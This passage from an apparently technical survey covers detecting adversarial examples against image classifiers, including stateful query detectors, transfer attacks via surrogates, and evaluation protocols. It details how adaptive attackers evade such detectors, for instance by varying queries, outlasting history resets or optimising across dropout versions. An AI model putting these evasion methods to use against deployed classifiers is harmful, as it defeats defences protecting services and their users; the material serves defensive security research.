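They set the threshold on CIFAR-10 so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training photographs if these arrived in random order. They then ran two label-only attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Both always succeeded, but one needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the other needed 14,720 and triggered 288. An attacker using the quicker method would have used up nearly 300 accounts to make one adversarial example.

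Those counts are close to the maximum possible. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can evaluate the next one, and it starts again after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) also derives this limit. At that rate, there would be about 6,376 and 289 detections. The detector therefore flagged the search practically every time it had enough history.

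### Matching fingerprints

Closing accounts does little to stop an attacker who can easily open more. Li and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, compares each query with queries from all users and rejects any query it flags, so it doesn't need to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes many tiny changes. It then writes the picture as one row of values and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for MNIST and ImageNet. A one-way hash function turns each run into a number from which the pixels cannot practically be recovered, and any change to the run produces an unrelated number. The hash also uses a random secret value, which acts as a replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's sense. The picture's fingerprint is the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order. Blacklight flags a query if it shares more than 25 hashes with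 any stored fingerprint.

Suppose two pictures each produce $N$ hashes, of which $D$ differ, and the fingerprint keeps $S$ of them. With a match threshold of $T$, the probability of a flag is at most

$$\sum_{k=T+1}^{S} \binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k} \Big/ \binom{N}{S}$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 runs. With $S = 50$ and $T = 25$, the formula gives almost 100% if a tenth of the runs differ, 44% if half differ and about 0.1% if 70% differ. Li and colleagues measured rates close to this limit.

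In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Blacklight faced five attack methods that were not designed to evade it, and it detected every attack before it succeeded. For four of the methods, it flagged at least 95% of the queries, usually starting within the first seven. For the fifth, which changes the picture more gradually from a distant starting point, it flagged between 62% and 95%. When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, though some of the attacks on digits and ImageNet usually failed within that limit even without a defence.

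Li and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged under 2% of the attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attackers succeeded when they carried on after each detection. The flagged share is low because the detector can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. The comparison measures what happens when attackers lose nothing by having an account closed, not how well each detector recognises a search.

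Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate below 0.1% for Blacklight on standard test datasets, which contain few near-copies. Chen and colleagues likewise set their threshold on a shuffled photo dataset. Neither the rate nor the threshold applies to customers who legitimately send similar pictures.

### An attacker and a fixed camera

In an invented example, a detector stores each user's last five queries and flags a new query if it closely matches at least three of them. One of its two users is an attacker altering a photograph of a cat, and the other is a fixed camera that photographs a parked car once a minute.

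| Query | Stored queries matched, either user | Attacker's score for "cat" | Camera's score for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3, flagged | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 4, flagged | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 5, flagged | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The detector flags both the attacker and the camera at the fourth query. Requiring five matches would only delay both alarms, and requiring closer matches might clear the attacker before the camera, because the camera's frames could be more alike than the attacker's pictures. But the attacker's scores fall steadily because each query builds on the answers to earlier ones, while the camera's scores vary without any trend.

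Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, built a detector around this difference. A soft label is a score, and the operator can see the scores even if customers can't. The detector first groups similar queries, using randomly chosen runs of pixel values. It counts a query as similar if at least about 33 of 45 runs match for CIFAR-10, or 7 of 75 for ImageNet. Once a group has 15 queries, the detector takes the label predicted for the first and follows that label's score through the group. A Ljung–Box test then checks whether the scores depend on earlier ones. In its simplest form, the test computes

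$$Q = \frac{n(n+2)}{n-1}\,r^2$$

where $n$ is the number of queries and $r$ is the correlation between each score and the next. The detector flags the group if a $Q$ at least this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

In the table, $r$ is 0.47 for the attacker and −0.13 for the camera. With only six queries, values at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 14% and 68% of the time, so the test would flag neither. If the attacker's score fell by equal steps over 15 queries, $r$ would be 0.8 and the probability would be about 0.06%.

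Lee, Fang and Chang compared their detector with Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries, with 100 sequences of each kind. They ran Blacklight with its original settings and again with settings chosen for the best overall accuracy. The table gives the number of sequences flagged, with CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet second:

| Sequence | Blacklight, original | Blacklight, retuned | Lee, Fang and Chang |
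|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One photograph with varying random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Retuning stopped Blacklight from flagging cameras but also made it miss about half of the attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) argue that such a trade-off is inherent in defences that look for similar queries, and derive upper limits on those defences' detection rates. The scores contain information that similarity doesn't, so using them can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks at the same time.

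The zeros in the last column probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. A test with a 2.5% threshold should flag about 2.5% of patternless sequences, and Lee, Fang and Chang measured 2% when they chose that threshold. A camera that sends one frame a minute produces 96 groups of 15 a day, so a 2% rate would mean about two false alarms per camera per day. Changing daylight could cause more, since a score that drifts down at dusk also depends on earlier scores.

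A second test mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 camera stills. The new detector flagged 98% to 100% of the attack queries, with an average false positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but then they would have to add up to 100%. The usual definition of a false positive rate, the share of innocent queries that were flagged, fits better because Blacklight's 31% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 29% of innocent queries that were camera stills. Under that definition, a rate of 6% is about 420 false alarms in a test with 50 attack queries.

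As Lee, Fang and Chang describe it, boundary detection flags an account when many of its queries have nearly equal scores for the two most likely labels. It is suited to detecting label-only searches, which stay near the decision boundary. Lee, Fang and Chang object that an attacker who is already that close to the boundary may be about to succeed and can finish from another account. A customer whose pictures are hard to classify could also be flagged.

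In 2025, Park and colleagues proposed query-update analysis, which examines the changes between successive queries instead of the pictures. An attacker's changes tend to build on one another, while a fixed camera's frames differ mainly because of noise and movement in the scene.

### Accounts, storage and privacy

Comparing queries across all users catches an attacker who spreads a search over several accounts, but it also flags more innocent queries. Two customers may upload the same popular photograph, or an app may resend a picture after losing its connection. Identical pictures have identical fingerprints, so Blacklight would reject the second copy. Li and colleagues prefer rejecting queries to closing accounts partly because a wrongly rejected query does little harm, but a security camera is useless if the service keeps rejecting its frames.

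Storage is less of an obstacle. At the time of Chen and colleagues' paper, Google's image service limited each user to 1,800 queries a minute, or 10.8 million in 100 hours. Encodings of that many pictures would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about $0.14 a month to store. Searching past queries takes more work. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel, but Blacklight can check a query against 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

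No operator can keep every query forever, so an attacker could stop at each rejection and wait for the detector's records to be cleared. Li and colleagues estimated that, with a daily reset, the fastest of their five attacks would take about three years. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues found triggered 97 detections. They calculated that avoiding them all would take over a year if the detector stored queries for 100 hours. If it stored the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push old ones out by sending others, but one adversarial example would then cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the defence. Rate limits and fees thus become part of the defence, although they wouldn't deter an attacker who expected to make more than $1,500 from each adversarial example.

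Keeping customers' pictures longer than necessary puts their privacy at risk, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Encodings and hashes reveal less than the pictures do, but they still let the operator discover that two accounts sent nearly the same photograph, which could link a person's private account to a public one.

### Attackers who vary their queries

An attacker who knows about the detector will try to make the queries less similar. Chen and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, and the best succeeded for 76% of pictures. It still triggered 97 detections on average, about a third as many as the faster of the two attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. Their detector was designed for services that return only labels, and they found that an adapted attack could succeed against it when the service also returned scores. Li and colleagues varied the queries in other ways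 and reported that Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded.

Adaptive attackers have still defeated several such defences, including Blacklight, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Liu and colleagues also report an adaptive attack that Blacklight never detected.

Defenders have responded by adding secrets and randomness. Lee, Fang and Chang randomise how their detector rounds pixel values, and they can accept looser matches because the score test removes many of the resulting false alarms. They tried two attacks that adapt to the detector on 20 pictures from each collection. Neither attack succeeded on any picture within 50,000 queries, whereas the same attacks evaded Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet pictures. However, no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They also tested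 only the similarity stage, so the experiment doesn't show how well the score test would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

### Query history as evidence of intent

A query history can provide evidence that someone chose an input for its effect, while a single picture often can't. Similarity alone is weak evidence, as the camera example shows. If each query depends on the model's earlier answers, the sender is probably using those answers to choose the next picture. A margin that keeps shrinking also suggests the sender is looking for an error.

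The sender may not want to exploit the error. A developer who plans to use the service might blur a photograph a little more each time to find out when the label becomes unreliable. The developer's query history would look much like an attacker's, with near-copies of one picture and a falling score. As with single pictures, a paid security tester's history could be identical to a criminal's.

Suppose a service has 10 attackers, 40 testers and developers running searches, and 200 fixed cameras. A detector based on similarity flags all 250 users, of whom 4% are attackers. Adding a score test that still flags every attacker, tester and developer but only 2% of the cameras leaves 54 flagged users, of whom 19% are attackers.

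The right response therefore depends on what the operator is trying to prevent. The operator needs only evidence of a search to reject the next near-copy of a query, and a rejection does little harm to a tester. Before closing an account or reporting its owner, the operator should check whether the person has permission to test the service and, if not, ask what the queries were for.

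## What data the attacker and the defender hold

An attacker may have data without having the model's parameters or searching by sending queries. A company might train a model on a public collection of images but keep the weights private, or publish the weights but keep the training images private. The guarantees available to a defender also depend on data, and differ according to whether the defender holds only clean images, examples of attacks too, or the whole batch of inputs that need judging.

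### Attacks built on a surrogate

An attacker with data like the defender's can train a surrogate for the target model. The attacker has the surrogate's parameters, so they can run gradient attacks on it directly. Carlini and Wagner note that the resulting adversarial examples often transfer, meaning they also fool the target, even when the two models differ in design and training data. A common explanation is that models trained for the same task on similar data learn similar decision boundaries.

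Carlini and Wagner used transfer to test limited-knowledge attackers, who lack the detector's parameters. They split the training data in half, trained one model on each half, and gave the attacker only one of them. Against Grosse and colleagues' detector, attacks made on the attacker's model succeeded on the defender's model 98% of the time. On the same digits, an attacker who did not know the detector existed had succeeded less than 1% of the time.

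Without the classifier's parameters, the attacker had to change the images more. With no detector in place, transfer took an average L2 change of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attacker who had the parameters. Adding the detector raised the average only from 5.1 to 5.3. People begin to notice changes to these digits at around 3.8, so many of the transferred images probably looked altered. An attacker who had to keep the changes invisible would have succeeded less often.

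For Metzen and colleagues' detector, Carlini and Wagner let the attacker keep the classifier and hid only the detector. Adversarial examples that barely crossed the surrogate's boundary transferred 84% of the time. Pushing them further past it raised the rate to 98%, with changes that were 28% larger but still invisible. (The paper names the images as MNIST digits here, although its other tests of this detector used CIFAR-10.)

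Attacking Feinman and colleagues' density detector took even less data. The defender used 95% of the training digits, and the attacker built a density estimate from the other 5%. The attack still succeeded, with changes no larger than when the attacker had full access. The detector's score is an average over training images of the predicted class, and an average over a small random sample is usually close to the average over all of them. Keeping secret which training images the defender used therefore does little to protect such a detector.

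In all these tests, the attacker's data came from the same collection as the defender's. Someone attacking a system trained on private medical scans might have to use scans from other hospitals and other machines, and these experiments don't show how well the attack would work then.

### Does it help to hide a defence?

A surrogate works best when it resembles the target, so an attacker benefits from knowing how the defender trained the target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured this benefit by running nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers. Some were ordinary models, and others came from a public collection of classifiers hardened against small perturbations. The table gives the share of images the target misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks. In each case, the hardened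 surrogate had middling robustness.

| Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| Hardened, CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| Hardened, ImageNet | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, the attacker does better by using a hardened surrogate against a hardened model and an ordinary surrogate against an ordinary one, although two of the weakest attacks didn't follow this pattern on hardened ImageNet models. Earlier evaluations used only ordinary surrogates, which made hardened models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate raised a hardened model's error rate by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for the best attack with a hardened surrogate. The surrogate's robustness mattered little, so an attacker doesn't need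 the best hardened model available.

Fenaux and colleagues then asked what a defender loses by announcing which kind of model it uses. They treated this as a game in which the attacker's gain is the target's error rate. For one attack on ImageNet, the gains were:

| | Defender uses an ordinary model | Defender uses a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses an ordinary surrogate** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
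| **Attacker uses a hardened surrogate** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If a defender always uses a hardened model and discloses this, the attacker uses a hardened surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender instead uses the ordinary model 21.5% of the time, at random and without revealing which model is running, the error rate is 36.07% with either surrogate. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points in this game. Across the nine attacks and two image collections, it raised the error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the increase was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

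These losses are tiny compared with the benefit of hardening the model at all, and a different selection of models could easily change them. They also depend on a rule of the game that makes the open defender commit to one kind of model but lets the secretive one randomise. A defender who published the 21.5% and hid only each random draw would still hold the attacker to 36.07%, because neither surrogate does better than that. The policy can therefore be public as long as the draw stays secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

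The study doesn't measure how much hiding a detector helps the defender, because the defended models it tests are classifiers designed to label adversarial examples correctly rather than detect them. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that hiding a detector can help much more. For Grosse and colleagues' detector, the attacker's success rate rose from under 1% to 98% once the attacker knew the design, although the informed attacker also made larger changes to the inputs.

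### Training on attacks or on clean data

Some defenders have adversarial examples, usually because they made them, and can train a detector to separate these from clean images, as Metzen and colleagues did. Others train the detector on clean images alone and reject whatever looks unusual. This method is anomaly detection, even when its purpose is to catch adversarial examples.

Training on attacks supports a promise about attacks of the same kind. If the detector catches 95% of a large fresh sample from the distribution $Q$ of attacks it was trained on, it should catch about 95% of later attacks from $Q$. For attacks from another distribution $Q'$, the true positive rate can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs:

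$$|\text{TPR}_Q - \text{TPR}_{Q'}| \le |Q-Q'|_{\text{TV}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. An attacker who designs a new method can easily bring the distance close to 1, where the inequality provides no useful guarantee.

Detectors often do better than this worst case. Carlini and Wagner found that the detectors of Grosse and Gong, trained on attacks that aimed for any wrong label, also caught attacks that aimed for a particular one. But Lee and colleagues' detector did much worse on one attack when they tuned it on another. The defender has to try new attacks on a trained detector to find out which ones it will catch. Having examples of an attack doesn't always help either, since Metzen and colleagues' detector did poorly on Carlini and Wagner's attacks even after training on them.

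A defender can control the false positive rate of a detector fitted to clean data. Suppose the defender sets aside 999 clean images that were not used to build the detector, computes their suspicion scores, and uses the tenth highest as the threshold. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the false positive rate is 1%, averaged over possible choices of the 999 images.

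This guarantee holds for any score, even a random number, so it provides no information about attacks. A clean-data detector catches an unseen attack only if the attack looks unusual by the chosen measure. On CIFAR-10, most adversarial examples looked more normal than the originals by Feinman and colleagues' density score. The defender avoids overfitting to known attacks but has to guess which measure future attacks will affect.

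Defenders can combine the two kinds of data, scoring inputs by their distance from clean images and using known attacks to choose the distance measure or the threshold. They can still easily control the false positive rate with fresh clean images, but the detection rate again depends on how much future attacks resemble the known ones.

### Moving a detector to a new classifier

Many detectors read the values inside the classifier they protect, so replacing the classifier also makes the detector's training data obsolete. In a new network, the values in a given layer have different meanings, and there may be more or fewer of them. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tried to reuse an old detector with only a little data for the new classifier.

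Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector takes values from four stages of the classifier and compresses each stage into a list of 128 numbers. A small network then compares the four lists and outputs the probability that the input is an attack. They first trained the whole detector on the old classifier, using clean images and many-step gradient attacks. For the new classifier, they froze the part that compares the lists and retrained only the compression step and a small correction, which adjusts each new list using the old classifier's list for the same image. The old classifier therefore has to keep running alongside the new one.

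Plugging the old detector into the new classifier without retraining gave an AUROC of 29.9%, worse than guessing. With retraining, GraphRectify averaged 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the same data. How much the old detector helped depended on the amount of data and on the images:

| Images | From scratch, 1% of data | GraphRectify, 1% | From scratch, 25% | GraphRectify, 25% |
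|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 82.6% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| STL-10 (photographs, few labelled) | 72.7% | 56.4% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 77.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 94.3% |

On two of the three datasets, training a new detector worked better than reusing an old one when data were scarcest, which is when a defender would most want to reuse one. One per cent of the STL-10 training images is only about 90 pictures, too few to learn a reliable correction. Averaged over the three datasets, GraphRectify did better than training a new detector once at least 5% of the data was available.

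The experiment also gives the defender less data than a real defender would often have. The old and new classifiers sort the same images into the same classes, and the old detector was trained on the full training set. A defender who still had those images could run them through the new classifier, attack it, and train a new detector on the results. GraphRectify is more useful to a defender who has lost the old images, or whose licence to use them has expired.

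Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector on attacks aimed only at the classifier and tested it on attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Their one-step attack reduced GraphRectify's AUROC to 83.6%, but a 100-step attack reduced it only to 91.2%, even though more steps should make evasion easier. The attack objective adds the classifier's loss to a term for evading the detector, and for most of the attacks that loss can keep growing after the label has changed. The extra steps in the longer attacks may therefore have gone toward increasing the classifier's loss after it was already fooled. Comparing GraphRectify with a detector trained from scratch is informative because both were tested on the same attacks, but a better attack might lower both scores considerably.

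### A private set of reference images

A detector can compare each input with a batch of clean images that only the defender has. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, did this for models that connect pictures with text, such as CLIP. These models turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should lie near the embedding of a matching caption. One of their scores is the average distance from an input's embedding $z$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the reference batch:

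$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \|z-z_j\|_2$$

Another score is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance:

$$k \,\Big/\, \sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_{\max}}{r_j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$th neighbour and $r_{\max}$ is the largest of these distances. GeoDetect computes this quantity at several layers and combines the results with a small classifier. The reference images are clean, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used both clean and attacked images to set the thresholds and train the classifier, so the defender holds both kinds of data.

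Their adaptive attacker knew the model, the type of detector and the score, but not the defender's reference batch. The attacker used a different clean batch and searched for a change that disrupted the picture's embedding while keeping the score low. The table gives AUROC for attacks on the picture alone, before and after the attacker took the score into account. ALBEF is another model that connects pictures and text, and Flickr30k and COCO are collections of captioned photographs.

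| Model and images | Nearest-neighbour distance | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 100% → 61.2% | 99.4% → 31.6% |
| CLIP, COCO | 100% → 68.4% | 99.98% → 83.8% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 99.8% → 51.4% | 95.0% → 71.8% |
| ALBEF, COCO | 98.5% → 71.5% | 91.8% → 89.9% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but in the table only the dimensionality score on COCO supports this. An AUROC of 51.4% is close to chance, and at 31.6% the detector usually scored the attacked pictures as more normal than the clean ones. The attacker did this without the defender's reference images, much as 5% of the digits had been enough against the density detector. However, AUROC alone doesn't show how many of the altered pictures still fooled the model. To find out how much hiding the batch contributes, someone would have to repeat the attack with the defender's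 own batch and compare the results.

GeoDetect also includes a theorem that adversarial examples lie further, on average, from random clean embeddings than clean examples do. The derivation assumes an attacker who pushes the embedding as far as possible from the clean distribution. The adaptive attacker instead looks for a harmful embedding with a normal score, so the theorem doesn't cover that attacker.

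### A game between an analyst and a forger

These experiments suggest that the attacker needs data from the right source more than the defender's exact data. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, Barni and Tondi (2013) proved something close to this for a simplified problem. In their motivating case, from forensics, an analyst has to decide whether a picture came from a particular camera, and a forger alters a picture from another source so that it passes.

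In the model, the camera is a source $X$ that emits symbols independently with probabilities $P_X$. The analyst receives a sequence of $n$ symbols and decides whether $X$ produced it. The forger starts with a sequence from another source $Y$ and may change it by an average of at most $D$ per symbol. The analyst may use only how often each symbol occurs, not their order, and must keep the false positive rate below $2^{-\lambda n}$ for some chosen $\lambda$.

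Suppose first that both players know $P_X$. Write $P_x$ for the symbol frequencies in the sequence. As $n$ grows, the analyst's best rule is to accept the sequence when

$$\mathcal{D}(P_x\|P_X) < \lambda - |\mathcal{X}|\frac{\log(n+1)}{n}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of different symbols. The forger's best reply is to bring this divergence as low as the distortion limit allows. The analyst's rule is the best one whatever the forger does, so neither player gains anything by guessing the other's plan.

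Coin flips give a simple example of this result. Let $X$ be a fair coin, let $Y$ land heads 70% of the time, and let $\lambda$ be 0.01. For long sequences, the analyst accepts anything between about 44.1% and 55.9% heads, so the forger has to turn over about 14.1% of the flips to reach that range. A forger who may change 15% of them succeeds nearly always, however long the sequence is. If the limit is 10%, the forger can usually get no lower than 60% heads, and the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. Barni and Tondi use the term "indistinguishability region" for the set of sources that a forger can disguise.

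Now suppose that neither player knows $P_X$ and both have only a training sequence from $X$. The analyst has $N$ training symbols with frequencies $P_t$. The best rule now compares both sequences with their combined frequencies $P_r$, accepting when

$$\mathcal{D}(P_x\|P_r) + \frac{N}{n}\,\mathcal{D}(P_t\|P_r)$$

is below a threshold close to $\lambda$. Barni and Tondi prove that the change favours the forger. The analyst must keep false alarms rare for every source that might have produced the training sequence, and so has to accept a wider range. In the coin example, the range widens by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+n/N}$. If the training sequence is as long as the one under test, the analyst accepts from about 41.7% to 58.3% heads, and the forger needs to turn over only 11.7% of the flips. With ten times as much training data, the forger needs 13.8%, almost as many as when the analyst knows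 the source exactly.

Barni and Tondi also compare a forger who has the analyst's own training sequence with one who has a separate sequence from the same source. The indistinguishability region is the same for both, so once the sequences are long enough, stealing the analyst's data doesn't let the forger disguise any additional sources.

Real images don't meet the model's assumptions because neighbouring pixels depend on each other. An analyst who could examine the order of the pixels might catch forgeries that can't be detected from frequencies alone. The model also has no classifier to fool, so the attacker's task is closer to making an altered house number pass as a CIFAR-10 photograph than to making a cat pass as a truck. Finally, the analyst in the model trusts the training data. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) examines the case in which that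 data has been corrupted.

### Seeing the test inputs before deciding

The defender usually builds a detector first, and the attacker then searches for inputs that get past it. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the defender act last. The defender trains a classifier, the attacker chooses a batch of test inputs, and the defender sees the whole unlabeled batch before deciding which inputs to reject. The attacker knows the training data, the classifier and the defender's algorithm, and may submit any inputs, with no perturbation budget.

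Goldwasser and colleagues show that the defender must be able to reject inputs and must see the test inputs before deciding which to reject. Without rejection, no classifier can guarantee correct labels for test inputs that look nothing like the training data. And if the defender decides what to reject before seeing the test inputs, an attacker who finds one misclassified input that the defender accepts can submit it many times.

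Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs on which the training data leave the answer open:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled data.
2. Search the same class of classifiers for one that agrees with $h$ on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and search again among the inputs that remain.
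4. Stop when no such classifier exists.

Suppose each rule in the class labels a number positive if it falls in some interval. The training data have positives from 2 to 5 and negatives at 0 and 8, and $h$ has learned the interval from 2 to 5. An attacker submits the number 6.5 fifty times in a batch of 1,000, and $\epsilon$ is 2%. The interval from 2 to 7 fits the training data equally well but labels 6.5 positive. The two rules disagree on 5% of the batch, so Rejectron rejects everything between 5 and 7. If the attacker had submitted 6.5 only once, the disagreement would have been 0.1% and Rejectron would have accepted it.

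To show that this works, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labelling rule belongs to the class and stays the same between training and testing. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training data, because $h$ makes no mistakes there. If $h$ were wrong on accepted inputs making up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on those inputs, and the search would not have stopped. The algorithm also rejects few normal inputs, because it never rejects a training input and new inputs from the same source resemble the training inputs.

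With $n$ training inputs and $n$ test inputs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of accepted errors and the share of normal inputs rejected are each at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. A linear rule on nine measurements has $d=10$, and holding both shares to 10% takes about 32,000 training inputs and as many test inputs. For a linear rule on the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it takes about 3.6 million of each, when the whole collection has 70,000 images. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do much better, since both quantities must grow in proportion to $d/\epsilon^2$. Without an attacker, ordinary learning needs only about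 $d/\epsilon$.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if no rule in the class is perfect. When the best rule has an error rate of $\eta$, no algorithm can in general reduce errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.

Rare attacks are a bigger problem in practice. The theorem limits errors as a share of the batch, so if attackers send 100 of a million inputs, a limit of 10% allows all of them to get through. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take more than 70 billion training inputs, even for the linear rule on nine measurements. The method is better suited to attackers who repeat themselves, like the spammers sending many variants of an explicit image.

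Goldwasser and colleagues also describe URejectron, a version that needs no labels. It searches for any two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. A defender can therefore add it to any kind of classifier, but this generality leads to some unnecessary rejections. In small experiments on handwritten letters, they either filled the test set with repeated copies of letters that a classifier got wrong, or trained on lower-case letters and included capitals in the test set. A simple form of URejectron kept accuracy high and rejected mostly the adversarial letters and the capitals.

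An online service can rarely wait for a full batch before it answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the method afterwards, for example once a day on all the images a filter has accepted. People can then inspect the images the method rejects and take down those the filter should have blocked.

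## How a detection claim is tested

An engineer can test an anomaly detector on a fixed set of anomalies that played no part in building it. If the detector catches 950 out of 1,000, its true positive rate is 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points, and a larger set would narrow that margin.

Running an attack on more images narrows the margin only for that attack. A claim to detect adversarial examples covers every change within the perturbation budget, including changes no tester has tried. If $r(a)$ is the detection rate under attack $a$, $T$ the set of attacks someone has tried and $A$ the set of all possible attacks, then

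$$\min_{a \in T} r(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in A} r(a)$$

The tester measures the left side, while the claim concerns the right. Trying another attack can lower the measured figure but never raise it.

A detector should also be tested against combinations of attacks. Suppose it catches 80% of the images from each of two attacks, but the images it misses are different for each attack. An attacker who tries both on every image gets 40% of the images past the detector, so the detection rate against that attacker is 60%. AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, runs several attacks for this reason.

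### A detector that survived its first attack

Feinman and colleagues' second detector shows how much depends on the attack. It uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The detector keeps dropout on after training and runs the classifier $L$ times on the same image. If $F_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$, the suspicion score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|F_i(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}F_i(x)\Big\|_2^2$$

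The score is the total variance of the probabilities across runs. If all 30 runs give the same label with full confidence, the score is 0. If one run gives a different label with full confidence, the score is 0.064, which is above the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST. At that threshold, the detector caught 96% of simple attacks and flagged under 1% of clean digits. It also caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, when those attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

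In their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an extra class, as they had with other detectors. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the detector stops most informed attackers.

They traced the failure to their objective. The score $U$ depends on the network's probabilities, which are much more sensitive to some changes in the logits than to others. With two labels, when one logit is 2 higher than the other, its label's probability changes by about 0.105 per unit change in the gap. When the gap is 10, the rate is about 2,300 times smaller. The gradient of $U$ is therefore almost zero when every run is confident, even if the runs disagree, and no single constant could balance the attacker's aims.

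Their second attack left $U$ out altogether. They fixed $K$ versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and minimised

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_j(x')$$

where $\ell_j$ measures how far version $j$ is from giving the attacker's chosen label. If enough versions agree on that label, other random versions probably will too, and the score stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

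It also needed larger changes, with the average L2 distance rising from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people might begin to notice, and to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the usual distance but still invisible. An image that fools many random versions of a network is similar to one that transfers between separately trained networks, which also requires larger changes. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they had not completely broken. The 98% figure was measured without a limit on the size of the changes, so a tester who allowed only much smaller ones might have found that the detector worked fairly well.

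### The protocol

Carlini and Wagner ended their study with recommendations for testing defences. Together with checks on the attack itself, they give the following sequence:

1. State what the attacker knows and wants, which distance measure applies and how large the budget is.
2. Try strong attacks that ignore the detector.
3. Try attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector together.
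4. Check that those attacks work, by varying the number of steps, the budget and the search method.
5. Report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, preferably with the whole ROC curve.
6. Repeat the tests on several datasets.
7. Release the code.

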